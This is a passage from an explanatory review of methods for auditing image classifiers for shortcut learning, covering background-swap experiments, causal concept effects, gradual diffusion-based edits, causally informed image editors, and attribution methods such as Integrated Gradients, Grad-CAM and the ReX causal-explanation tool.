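With the stronger correlation, the network more than doubled the share of bird pixels it labelled as the wrong bird, while the share it missed altogether rose by only 1.4 percentage points. For cats and dogs, the network missed no more of the animal than before but confused the two more often. The pattern held for all eight combinations of network and training method on the birds, and for six of the eight on the cats and dogs. The evidence from real photographs is therefore weaker, and it comes from only 500 test pictures.

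In these comparisons, the researchers intervened on both the training data and the test pictures, where they replaced the background with its average colour. Networks trained on the 95% version still confused the animals at least as often as those trained on the 50% version, and confused the birds noticeably more often. So removing the misleading background at test time didn't fully undo the effect of training. The networks had probably learned less about how the two birds differ, because the background had made that knowledge almost unnecessary.

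### What cutting and pasting leaves behind

Cut-out objects often have rough edges or a thin fringe of their old background, and a network may react to these instead of the new scene. Same-class swaps control for this on average. *How Far Is Too Far?* also measured the jump in brightness and colour at the object's edge in 30,000 composites. Adjusting for these jumps barely changed the estimated effect of mismatch. Differences in how hard each cut-out was to recognise mattered more. Adjusting for these differences, and for position, size and scene, reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points.

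Lighting is harder to control. A cow photographed at noon looks wrong on a beach at sunset, and a classifier that fails on the image might be reacting to the light instead of the sand. The composites in that study vary in brightness, but the variation doesn't follow the light in the scene. The study acknowledges that it can't fully separate visual compatibility from meaning. An editing model can blend an object into its surroundings more smoothly, but it may redraw part of the object.

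Removing an object can also leave its outline behind. In *Noise or Signal*, the nine-class ResNet-50 classified 34% of pictures correctly when a black rectangle hid the object, and 56% when the black area followed the object's contour. Following the contour leaves more scenery visible, but it also shows the object's silhouette. Even a rectangle shows the object's size. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds, with no scenery to learn from, still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing.

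The same problem affects one result of Achara and colleagues. When they filled the birds with a flat average colour, the networks still marked the bird's area fairly accurately. They conclude that the scenery alone can locate the bird, but a simpler explanation is that the bird-shaped patch showed where the bird was.

After an object is cut out of an image, filling the hole with generated scenery removes the silhouette but can add new clues about the object. Xiao and colleagues avoided generated fillings because the generating model might learn to fill a hole on a flower with an insect. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, a person inspected each filled scene and repeated the filling where traces of the object remained.

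Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, change the background in CLIP's internal representation of a picture instead of editing pixels. They split the representation into contributions from the picture's patches, estimate which contributions belong to the object, and combine these with representations of other scenes. This leaves no visible seams, but it assumes that the object's patches carry information only about the object. The segmentation networks give reason to doubt this, because after training on the 95% version, their representation of the animal's own area also carried information about the kind of scene around it.

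Some combinations of object and background hardly ever occur. COVAR puts every class in every setting, so it includes great white sharks in living rooms. A failure on such a picture still shows that the background affects the output, but the average over all 20 settings doesn't predict how often the classifier will fail in use. To estimate that rate, an auditor should choose replacement backgrounds in roughly the proportions that users will encounter. Photographs sorted by background, such as CounterAnimal's, show animals where they actually stood, so they help identify plausible backgrounds. Swapping backgrounds within that range can then test how much of the difference in accuracy the background causes.

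## Editing one property and measuring its effect on the prediction

Many properties, unlike the background, don't occupy a separate region of the picture. Age, for example, affects the skin, the hair and the shape of the features, so an auditor can't cut it out of a face. To test such a property, the auditor needs a counterfactual image, a second version of the picture where only that property differs.

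### An average effect for any property with a name

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that works for any property someone can name and change. A concept C is a property that a picture either has (C = 1) or lacks (C = 0), and f(I) is the classifier's score for one label on image I. The causal concept effect is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

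where E stands for the average over images. To calculate it, the auditor makes two versions of every picture, one with the property and one without, and subtracts the average scores. The plain difference leaves out the intervention:

E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0].

Comparing pictures that happen to have the property with pictures that lack it mixes the property's effect with the effects of everything else that differs between the two groups.

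Goyal and colleagues illustrate the problem with cars and bicycles, which often appear in the same photographs. In an example with invented numbers, a collection has 100 photographs from a city and 100 from the countryside. Cars appear in 80% of the city photographs and 20% of the countryside photographs. Bicycles appear in 60% of the city photographs and 10% of the countryside photographs, whether or not there is a car. A classifier scores the label "bicycle" at 0.80 if there is a bicycle and 0.10 if there is none, and adds 0.10 if there is a car.

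| Photographs | Number | Share with a bicycle | Average "bicycle" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that contain a car | 100 | 50% | 0.55 |
| Those that contain no car | 100 | 20% | 0.24 |
| All, with a car added where there was none | 200 | 35% | 0.445 |
| All, with every car removed | 200 | 35% | 0.345 |

The plain difference is 0.31, but the causal concept effect is 0.10. The remaining 0.21 arises because the city is a common cause of cars and bicycles.

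The paper's demonstration uses pictures of a single bar. The label is the bar's direction, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. The researchers draw the bars, so they can change any bar's colour and calculate exactly how that affects the prediction.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal concept effect of colour | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
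| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the network ignores colour, but the plain difference is still 0.21, almost exactly what the make-up of the dataset would produce. If horizontal and vertical bars are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so any accurate classifier will give the two colours average scores about 0.20 apart, whatever cue it uses. In another run, a network with enough training data ignored colour even though 90% of the horizontal bars and only 10% of the vertical ones were red.

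For that network, the concept-testing method TCAV gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. TCAV finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then measures the share of pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the label's score. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and label probably inflated the result. Another possible reason is that TCAV measures how often a step raises the label's score and not by how much, so a tiny effect would still get 1.0 if it occurred in every picture.

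In a test with photographs, the researchers pasted one cut-out object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, which they chose because the two are easy to confuse. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers in the training set contained the object, adding it raised the "bathroom" score by 0.69 on average, while the plain difference was 0.84. With rooms that were easier to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object, so a network's use of an accidental cue depends partly on how hard the valid cues are to learn.

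The causal concept effect is an average, so opposite effects cancel. If adding a hat raised the score by 0.3 in half of the pictures and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half, the effect would be zero even though the score changed in every picture. The result also depends on how the experimenter changes the property, since pasting the same parked car into every street is a different intervention from adding cars of many kinds.

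Most properties are harder to change than the colour of a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code plus labels for the class and the concept. They either generated both versions of an image from a random code, or encoded a real image and rebuilt it with the concept reversed. For the bars in the third row of the table, the first method gave an estimate of 0.59, close to the true effect of 0.58. The second method, the only one that can explain the prediction for a particular image, gave 0.30.

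### Strengthening an edit step by step

An average over many photographs may not hold for the one that an auditor is looking at, where the property could be hidden or other cues could outweigh it. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, the conference version of the paper with the cats and dogs, therefore work on one photograph at a time and change the property gradually:

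1. Choose a photograph and write an instruction, such as "change the fur color to black".
2. Give both to an image editor based on a diffusion model. Each time the model removes some noise, it estimates the noise once with the instruction and once without it, and combines the two estimates as e(without) + s × (e(with) − e(without)). The number s is the strength of the edit.
3. Repeat the edit with increasing strengths. For one dog, Penzel and Denzler raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which makes 92 pictures.
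4. Run the classifier on every picture and keep the outputs in order.
5. Calculate how much the output changes from step to step, on average.
6. Test whether that change could be random.

The measure in step 5 is the expected property gradient magnitude:

E[|∇F|] = (|∇F(I₁)| + |∇F(I₂)| + … + |∇F(Iₙ)|) / n.

F(Iₖ) is the classifier's output for the k-th picture, and ∇F(Iₖ) is the rate at which the output changes at that picture. For every picture except the first and last, this rate is roughly half the difference between the outputs for the next picture and the previous one. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by about one percentage point per step.

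Penzel and Denzler use the example of a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white to explain why intermediate steps are needed. An age classifier might become less certain that the person is young as the hair turns grey, then more certain again when it is white, because some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. With five pictures, the score for "young" might be 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Comparing only the first and last pictures would suggest that hair colour has no effect, because their scores are the same. However, the absolute rates of change at the five pictures are 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.24.

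With only two pictures, the formula reduces to the absolute difference between their scores. Averaging this difference over many photographs gives a measure similar to the causal concept effect, except that opposite effects do not cancel.

Random jitter in the outputs can also produce a high score. The permutation test in step 6 shuffles the outputs 10,000 times, recalculates the score each time, and checks whether the true order's score is unusual. In a smooth series, neighbouring outputs are similar, and shuffling puts dissimilar ones side by side, so a real effect often scores lower than the shuffled versions. The test can distinguish an orderly change from noise, but it doesn't show that the change is large.

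### Dark cats, light dogs and coloured patches

To check the method, Penzel and Denzler needed networks with a known fault. The one trained on dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs had failed when the colouring was reversed. They trained a second network on light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs, and its accuracy also fell when the colouring was reversed, from 93% to 48%. A third, trained on all the pictures, stayed between 89% and 93% accurate on every test set.

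These figures compare different animals. To test a single photograph, the researchers darkened the fur of one light-furred dog, and separately darkened the background.

| Network | Fur: score | Fur: label changed? | Background: score | Background: label changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all colours | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Trained on dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
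| Trained on dark dogs and light cats | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

Both biased networks labelled the dog by its fur colour rather than its species. As the fur got darker, the prediction of the network trained on dark cats changed from "dog" to "cat", and that of the network trained on dark dogs changed from "cat" to "dog". The unbiased network predicted "dog" throughout, but its score for "cat" also rose, which explains why its fur score is almost as high as those of the biased networks. For this dog, the change of label distinguishes the biased networks from the unbiased one much better than the fur score does. The fur scores differ more clearly over all the dark-furred test cats, whose fur the researchers lightened. They were 0.0015 for the unbiased network, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

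All six results in the table passed the permutation test, even the background score of 0.00006. A change of that size would add up to only about half a percentage point over 92 pictures.

Comparing the fur score with the background score is less reliable than comparing networks. One step of editing strength does not change either property by a fixed amount, so the same series of steps could turn the fur black but barely dim the background. Comparing networks avoids this problem when they all receive the same edited pictures.

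Penzel and Denzler also used the score to predict which edits would change a network's output. For the biased networks, its predictions were correct for 82% to 84% of the pictures, while methods that draw heat maps of important pixels reached at most 68%. This advantage is expected because the score is computed from the same series of outputs used to check whether the prediction changed.

Their medical example does not need a generator. In a public archive of skin images, coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles, so a network can learn to associate patches with the label "harmless". The researchers trained four architectures on data in which half of the mole pictures had a patch, and again on data without patches. They then added cut-out patches to ten pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and varied them from invisible to fully opaque. The patches affected the networks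 trained with patches more (scores of 0.0021 to 0.0053) than those trained without them (0.0006 or less). In one of the biased networks, a ResNet-18, the average prediction changed from melanoma to harmless mole. The patches had little effect on the unbiased networks, so it is unlikely that they simply hid the cancer.

Penzel and Denzler also tested a real intervention by rotating toy animals on a turntable and photographing them. CLIP generally matched a toy best with its correct name when the photo showed the toy from the side, and worst when it showed the front or back.

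A property's effect on the prediction can change during training. In one network that classified faces as young or old, the effect of grey hair on a single photograph rose and fell between passes through the training data, even though the network classified the original photograph correctly after every pass. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after retraining.

### Should an older face also have greyer hair?

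Ageing a person often turns their hair grey, whereas darkening a dog's fur has no obvious effect on the rest of its body. An editor that ages a person can wrinkle the skin and leave the hair brown, or it can let the hair change too. The first edit measures the direct effect of age on the prediction, with hair colour held fixed. The second measures the total effect, which also includes the effects of changes that ageing causes, such as grey hair.

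*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines a causal model of the named properties, a generator that turns those properties into an image, and the classifier. It calculates the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that a picture that lacks a property and has a certain prediction would get a different prediction if it were given that property.

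In one example, an age classifier labelled a photograph of a woman "young". The causal model has arrows from age to both grey hair and glasses, so the researchers generated four older versions of her.

| Version of the photograph | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|
| Older, with no other change | Young |
| Older, with grey hair | Old |
| Older, with glasses | Old |
| Older, with grey hair and glasses | Old |

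The probability of sufficiency is zero if only her age changes, and 12.1% if the consequences of ageing follow. The 12.1% is the causal model's estimate of the chance that she would have grey hair, glasses or both if she were old. Across all young faces classified as young, the probability was similar with age changed alone (96.6%) and with its consequences included (97.2%). The difference was larger for make-up. Among young women without make-up whom another classifier labelled "not attractive", adding make-up alone changed the label with a probability of 35.3%, compared with 41.0% when make-up could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows in the causal model.

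Changing a property alone shows whether the classifier uses it, while also changing whatever that property affects shows how the classifier would treat the same people if they were older or wore make-up. The second kind of edit requires a correct causal model of the world, and an error in that model would make the result wrong even if the auditor measured the classifier's outputs perfectly.

Two properties can be correlated without either causing the other. Age and gender are correlated in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that Bjøru and colleagues used, but ageing does not change a person's gender, so they drew no arrow between the two in their causal graph. They used a language model to choose the direction of many other arrows. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling but acknowledged that the correlation could instead come from how the photographs were selected.

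Some generators use a causal graph when editing images. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) adds a small trainable module to an existing text-to-image model. The method first finds the noise from which the model would generate a given photograph. It then sets the chosen property to its new value and uses learned equations to update the properties that depend on it. Finally, it generates a picture with the new values, starting from the same noise to help preserve the person's identity.

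The paper tests the graph's role on drawings of a pendulum, a lamp and a shadow, where the pendulum's angle and the lamp's position determine the shadow. The table shows the average errors after editing the lamp's position.

| Causal graph | Error in pendulum angle | Error in shadow length | Error in shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.235 | 0.155 |
| Wrong | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
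| Right | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

Without a graph, moving the lamp sometimes moved the pendulum too. The wrong graph mostly prevented this, but the error in the shadow's length was twice as large as with the right graph. Users can replace the graph without retraining the image generator, so an auditor could use one generator for both kinds of edit. The laws of optics determine the correct graph for the pendulum, but for faces someone has to justify each arrow in the graph.

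### How edits fail, and how to check them

An edit may fail to change the intended property. If the fur stays light after an instruction to darken it, we cannot tell from an unchanged prediction whether the classifier uses fur colour. Researchers usually check an edit by running a separate classifier that recognises the property. *Causal-Adapter* does this for its own edits and for those of three general-purpose editors, using a sample of CelebA faces.

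| Editor | Age edit worked | Gender edit worked | Baldness edit worked | Gender unchanged after a beard edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Adapter | 72% | 100% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 62% | 90% | 94% | 36% |
| Flux.1-Kontext-Dev | 34% | 46% | 76% | 44% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 44% | 68% | 94% | 50% |

No editor was reliable for every property. Causal-Adapter did best on age and gender and worst on baldness.

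The last column concerns another failure, in which the edit also changes something else. Adding a beard should not change a person's gender, but according to the checking classifier, gender stayed the same in at most half of the faces. The editors may have made women look like men. In an early version of Causal-Adapter, adding a beard to a woman also gave her masculine facial features. However, the checking classifier may itself use beards as a cue for "man", in which case it would classify a correctly edited bearded woman as a man. Distinguishing these explanations requires someone to look at the pictures.

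Evaluations need to report both whether an edit changed the intended property and whether other properties stayed the same, because the second check alone can also favour an editor that does very little. On the full CelebA test set, an older generator, the hierarchical variational autoencoder, scored 99.4 out of 100 for preserving gender after beard edits, against 74.5 for Causal-Adapter. But it was worse at changing the beard, scoring 44.1 against 52.1.

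Penzel and Denzler inspected their edited images and found that when they tried to change only the background, their image editor sometimes altered the animal and left the background nearly unchanged. In one case it replaced the animal entirely. They switched to a simple formula that brightens or darkens pixels near the edge of the picture. Even with this formula, the unbiased network classified some dogs as cats at the strongest settings, perhaps because the formula also affected part of the animal.

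An editor can also change a picture in ways unrelated to the instruction. The generator used by Bjøru and colleagues treats age as either young or old. When they changed another property and kept age set to young, the generator could make someone approaching old age look younger. If the prediction then changed, the auditor might wrongly attribute that to the other property. To check for such unintended changes, the auditor can request no edit and measure how much the picture and the classifier's output change anyway. The auditor can also reverse an edit and compare the result with the original photograph, as *Causal-Adapter* does for glasses and smiles.

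The hardest failure to detect occurs when the generator has learned the same correlations as the classifier. If cars and bicycles often appear together in the generator's training pictures, it may add a bicycle whenever it adds a car. The measured effect of cars would then include the effect of bicycles, which is the error the intervention was supposed to remove.

Goyal and colleagues propose two tests of the whole procedure. The first changes the property that the label names, such as turning a 3 into a 7 for a digit classifier, which should have a large effect. They measured an effect of 0.152. The maximum is 0.2, because the score can fall by 1 for one digit and rise by 1 for another, and the sizes of these changes are averaged over ten digits. The second test adds a random mark unrelated to the digit, which should have no effect, and they measured an effect of 0.003.

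They caution that an estimate can pass these tests and still be wrong, though failing them suggests that it is badly wrong. The second test is rather easy, because a random mark has no correlations for the generator to learn. A harder version would use a property that correlates with the label but that the classifier is known to ignore. The bars with 60% and 40% red are such a case, and the two generated estimates for them were 0.02 and 0.00, close to the true value of zero.

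### What photographs leave undecided

The causal hierarchy theorem formalizes Pearl's claim that observations alone cannot determine the answers to questions about interventions or counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) applies the theorem to image generators and proves that photographs and their labels almost never determine how a picture should change when someone edits a property. A generator can therefore reproduce the training distribution perfectly and still make the wrong edits.

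In their example, 20% of the young people and 40% of the old people in a collection have grey hair. If an editor makes a young man without grey hair look old, how likely should his hair be to turn grey?

| How hair colour arises | Probability that his hair turns grey |
|---|---|
| Age affects hair, and having grey hair when young is unrelated to having it when old | 40% |
| Age affects hair, and nobody with grey hair when young would lose it when old | 25% |
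| A hidden factor affects both age and hair, and age itself has no effect on hair | 0% |

All three accounts produce the same photographs in the same proportions, so no amount of such data can show which is right. Knowing the causal graph rules out the third account but doesn't distinguish between the first two, which have the same graph.

The graph does limit the answer to between 25% and 50%. Of 100 people, 20 would have grey hair when young and 40 when old. If all 20 would keep it, 20 of the other 80 must turn grey, which is 25%. If all 20 would lose it, 40 of the other 80 must turn grey, which is 50%. Under the reasonable assumption that ageing doesn't remove grey hair, the answer is 25%.

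Pan and Bareinboim suggest choosing a "care set" of properties that matter for the question, and requiring the generator to stay within such limits only for those properties. Gender is an easier case than hair because their graph has no arrow from age to gender, so the edited man must remain a man with 100% probability.

The theorem matters most for total effects, which depend on what would have happened to the person. For a direct effect, the auditor needs only two pictures that differ in one property, and can check that they do without knowing how people age. But the check has to cover properties that nobody labelled. In another of Pan and Bareinboim's examples, half of the people smile at every age. A generator that reversed the smile whenever it changed the age would match those data perfectly. The auditor would notice a vanished smile, but might miss a slight change in skin tone or sharpness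 that the classifier also uses.

Penzel and Denzler accept that the theorem applies to their editor, but point out that it learned from pairs of pictures showing the same scene before and after an edit, which are closer to interventional data than a collection of separate photographs is. However, those pairs were synthetic, so the editor could have picked up errors from the software that made them. The skin patches and the turntable avoid this problem because the experimenters controlled the change directly. Experimenters can't do this for a property like a person's age, so the auditor has to state the causal graph behind a total effect and report a range if the graph allows several answers.

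## Explaining one prediction by the pixels it depends on

An auditor has to name a property before editing it, but can make an attribution map without guessing which property matters. This is a heat map of a single picture that scores each pixel by its importance for the prediction. People usually read it as showing which parts of the picture led to the label.

### Two ways to draw a map

Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, compares the picture with a baseline, usually a plain black image. It fades the picture in from the baseline in small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient for every pixel, which is the rate at which the label's score changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. The importance of pixel i is

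importance of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for i over all steps,

where xᵢ is the pixel's value in the picture and bᵢ its value in the baseline. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel with a value of 0.8 and an average gradient of 0.5 gets an importance of 0.4. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, however steep its gradient.

Occlusion is a masking method that slides a blank square across the picture and records how far the label's score falls at each position. If covering the head lowers the "cow" score from 0.90 to 0.50, and covering some grass lowers it only to 0.88, the recorded drop is 0.40 for the head and 0.02 for the grass.

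In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) call gradient methods correlational. This is a little unfair, since a gradient does describe the effect of changing a pixel, though only by a tiny amount. An auditor who asks whether the grass matters wants to know the effect of a large change to the whole patch of grass. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that a pixel can have a large gradient even when other parts of the picture carry the same information. A pixel with a small gradient can also be necessary for the prediction.

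Occlusion makes larger changes, but only in one place at a time. Like the tests that remove a single cue, it can miss a part that the classifier uses if another part is enough to produce the label.

Auditors often compare the map of important pixels with the outline of the object. They take important pixels on the object as a sign of a sound classifier and important pixels in the background as a sign of a shortcut.

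### Maps of networks with a known fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They trained networks on pictures with planted artefacts and verified that the networks relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, tests of named concepts, and rankings of the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user did not know what the artefact was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attribution maps could also indicate that a network relied on an artefact when it did not.

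*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations. It compares the explanations of networks that have learned a shortcut with those of networks that haven't. A difference between the two would show that the explanations contain some information about the shortcut. But an auditor usually has only one network, so can't make this comparison.

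Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested what makes a map highlight a mark in a picture. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each and a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. They measured performance by the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. For networks trained on the first set, this probability fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer matched the animal, so they had learned to use the watermark. Networks trained on the second set scored 0.89 whether or not the test pictures had watermarks.

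The researchers then drew maps with five attribution methods for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained (R²).

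| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Whether the test picture has a watermark | 45% to 67% |
| Whether the watermark matched the animal in training (first set against second) | 2% to 3% |
| Which of the three training sets the network learned from | 8% to 31% |

The last row is higher than the second because the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detecting filter, which involves no network, also highlighted the watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that importance depends far more on visual salience than on what the network has learned.

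Some of that importance may be justified, however. A watermark that is useless for telling cats from dogs can still affect the output, for example if the network has learned to subtract it from the fur underneath. It can also worsen the predictions of networks trained without watermarks, whose scores fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on pictures where most of the dogs and few of the cats had one. The results in the table are therefore strong evidence that maps can't distinguish a shortcut from an irrelevant mark, but weaker evidence that the highlighted pixels had no effect.

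In another experiment, whose results are harder to explain away, they reversed the colour encoding so that larger numbers stood for darker pixels, and repeated the study. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. Yet two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and Integrated Gradients did so for two of the three training sets. The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why. If the baseline is zero, reversing the encoding changes the baseline from black to white, so bright pixels are now close to it and get little importance.

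Finding the source tag on the horse pictures is a well-known success for attribution maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. Clark and colleagues tested this method with the same settings, and their results suggest that the method might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had ignored it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures and pasting it onto the Ferrari picture proved that the classifier used it.

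### Is importance in the background a bad sign?

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. In one version, each sign stood in its usual surroundings, so warnings about wildlife appeared in the countryside and warnings about children in towns. In the other, the surroundings were random. For each network, the researchers calculated the share of positive importance that fell on the sign. They measured importance with Kernel SHAP, which masks many combinations of squares to estimate what each contributes, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the features that raise the label's score and highlights the regions where they are most active.

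Training on the usual surroundings generally shifted importance slightly towards the background. With Kernel SHAP and moderate variation in camera angle, the sign's share of importance was 65.4% for a ConvNeXt-Small network trained on random surroundings and 63.3% for one trained on the usual ones. Importance shifted this way in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM.

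The task had a larger effect. When the researchers trained the same architecture only on round, only on triangular or only on rectangular signs, the share on the sign rose by 4, 7 and 3 percentage points. A network that has to tell triangles from circles needs the edge where the sign meets its surroundings, so the pixels just outside the sign are evidence of its shape. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to learn, which may explain part of the rise.

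Using the background did little harm here. On signs in random surroundings, ConvNeXt-Small scored 99.80% after training on the usual surroundings and 99.83% after training on random ones (both with a frontal view). On signs in their usual surroundings, the scores were 99.89% and 99.88%, respectively. The task was too easy to show how much damage a strong dependence on the background could do. But the study shows that importance in the background does not always indicate a fault, so an auditor has to look for its cause first.

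A heatmap that highlights the object can be misleading too. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives an example in which Grad-CAM highlighted the object, but a ResNet-50's predictions reflected the picture's context.

### Pixels that are enough for the label

Another approach starts from a definition of explanation. The theory of actual causality defines when one particular event caused another. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply it to classifiers and illustrate it with an election in which three people vote and a candidate needs only one vote to win. If all three vote for the candidate, removing any one vote changes nothing, so a test like occlusion would rate every vote as unimportant. Yet each vote was enough to win, and in their account each one separately explains the result.

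Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, turn this into a method. Their causal model of a prediction has two layers. The first has a variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a fixed masking value, such as black, replaces it. The second is a single variable O, which is 1 if the classifier gives the partly masked picture the same label as the original and 0 if it doesn't. An arrow runs from every pixel variable to O, and none runs between pixel variables.

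An explanation is a set of pixels E that meets two conditions:

- The classifier gives the original label when the pixels in E keep their values and all others are masked.
- No smaller set within E is enough for that label.

They prove that this matches a standard definition of an actual cause, as long as the fully masked picture gets a different label from the original. In the fully masked picture, masking the pixels in E is an actual cause of the label's absence.

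Each pixel also gets a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains the pixel).

If the smallest explanation that contains a pixel has 500 pixels, its responsibility is 0.002. If no explanation contains it, its responsibility is zero.

Finding exact explanations is impractical. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so there are 2^50,176 possible sets of pixels. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set is an explanation is too hard for any known efficient method in the worst case. Their tool, ReX, finds approximate explanations.

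### ReX on a picture cut into four

Suppose a photograph shows a cow's head in the upper left quarter and its body in the lower left, with only pasture and sky on the right. The classifier outputs "cow" if it receives both the head and the body. ReX works as follows:

1. Cut the picture into four rectangles with randomly placed lines. Here they happen to be equal quarters.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible quarters except none and all, which makes 14 pictures. Three of them get the label "cow": both left quarters alone, and both left quarters with either of the right ones.
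3. Calculate each quarter's responsibility. The smallest sufficient set has two quarters, so each left quarter gets 1/2. The right quarters get zero, because the label doesn't need them.
4. Cut the upper left quarter into four again and repeat the test, keeping the lower left quarter visible. Then do the reverse. Continue until the pieces have fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces have the same responsibility.
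5. Start again with a different random cut, 20 times by default. Spread each piece's responsibility evenly over its pixels and average the results.
6. Mask the whole picture and restore the pixels one by one, starting with the highest responsibility, until the classifier outputs "cow" again. The restored pixels are the explanation.

The repetition matters because a single cut can fail to distinguish between parts of the picture. If the cow stood in the middle, each quarter might contain a necessary piece of it, and all four would get 1/4.

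ReX's last step intervenes on the classifier itself, so its explanation is certain to be sufficient for the label with that masking value. It may still contain pixels that are not necessary for the label.

### How small and how accurate?

Chockler and colleagues report that explanations cover 3% to 5% of the picture on average for the two convolutional networks they tested, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Large. For a vision transformer, the averages ranged from 14% to 22% across the four test datasets.

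The researchers compared ReX with other methods by ranking the pixels by each method's map and then applying step 6. Of these other methods, LIME masks segments of the picture and fits a simple model to the results, while RISE averages the results of many random masks. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50. VOC and ECSSD are collections of pictures in which people have outlined the objects. For the last column, the researchers pasted black patches onto ImageNet pictures in places where the patches did not change the label.

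| Method | Size of explanation (ImageNet) | Insertion score (ImageNet) | Share on the object (VOC) | Share on the object (ECSSD) | Share outside the pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 64% | 62% | 97% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 32% | 67% | 85% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 30% | 65% | 89% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 29% | 55% | 88% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 0.53 | 22% | 42% | 88% |

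The insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence in the label rises as pixels are restored in ranked order. It is the average confidence during this process divided by the confidence for the whole picture. It can exceed 1 because some pixels lower confidence in the label, and a good ranking restores those last.

ReX did best on most of these measures, but not all. On ECSSD, the Grad-CAM and LIME explanations had larger shares on the object than the ReX explanations did. With the vision transformer, LIME had a higher insertion score than ReX on all four collections.

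The measures are open to question. Size favours ReX, which searches for a small sufficient set. The share on the object is a fair measure only if the network uses the object. If a network recognises boats by the water, a correct explanation would lie in the water and get a low score. The pasted patches are a fairer test because the researchers had checked that adding them left the label unchanged. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) argues that any masking value chosen for insertion scores favours some attribution methods over others.

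### Does covering the ear change the eye?

The model has no arrows between pixels, so it treats them as causally independent. Chockler and Halpern adopt this assumption because it makes explanations much easier to compute, but they say that it "in general, is not true in practice". For example, if some pixels show a cat's ear, the pixels below them should show an eye. They leave the causal structure among pixels to future work.

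In an earlier version of the ReX paper, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025) admit that causal independence between pixels might seem far-fetched but defend it as accurate for images. Covering a cat's ear with a patch doesn't change the pixels that show its eye. In the 2026 version, they add that a classifier works on the data and not on what the picture represents. The ear and the eye are correlated because they belong to the same cat, and covering one disrupts that correlation without changing the other.

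This reply is convincing if the question is what drives the classifier's output, because the auditor directly sets the pixels the classifier receives. But masking can't show how the classifier would label a photograph of a cat that really had no ears. Such a cat's head would have a different outline and its fur would lie differently, much as ageing a face also changes the hair.

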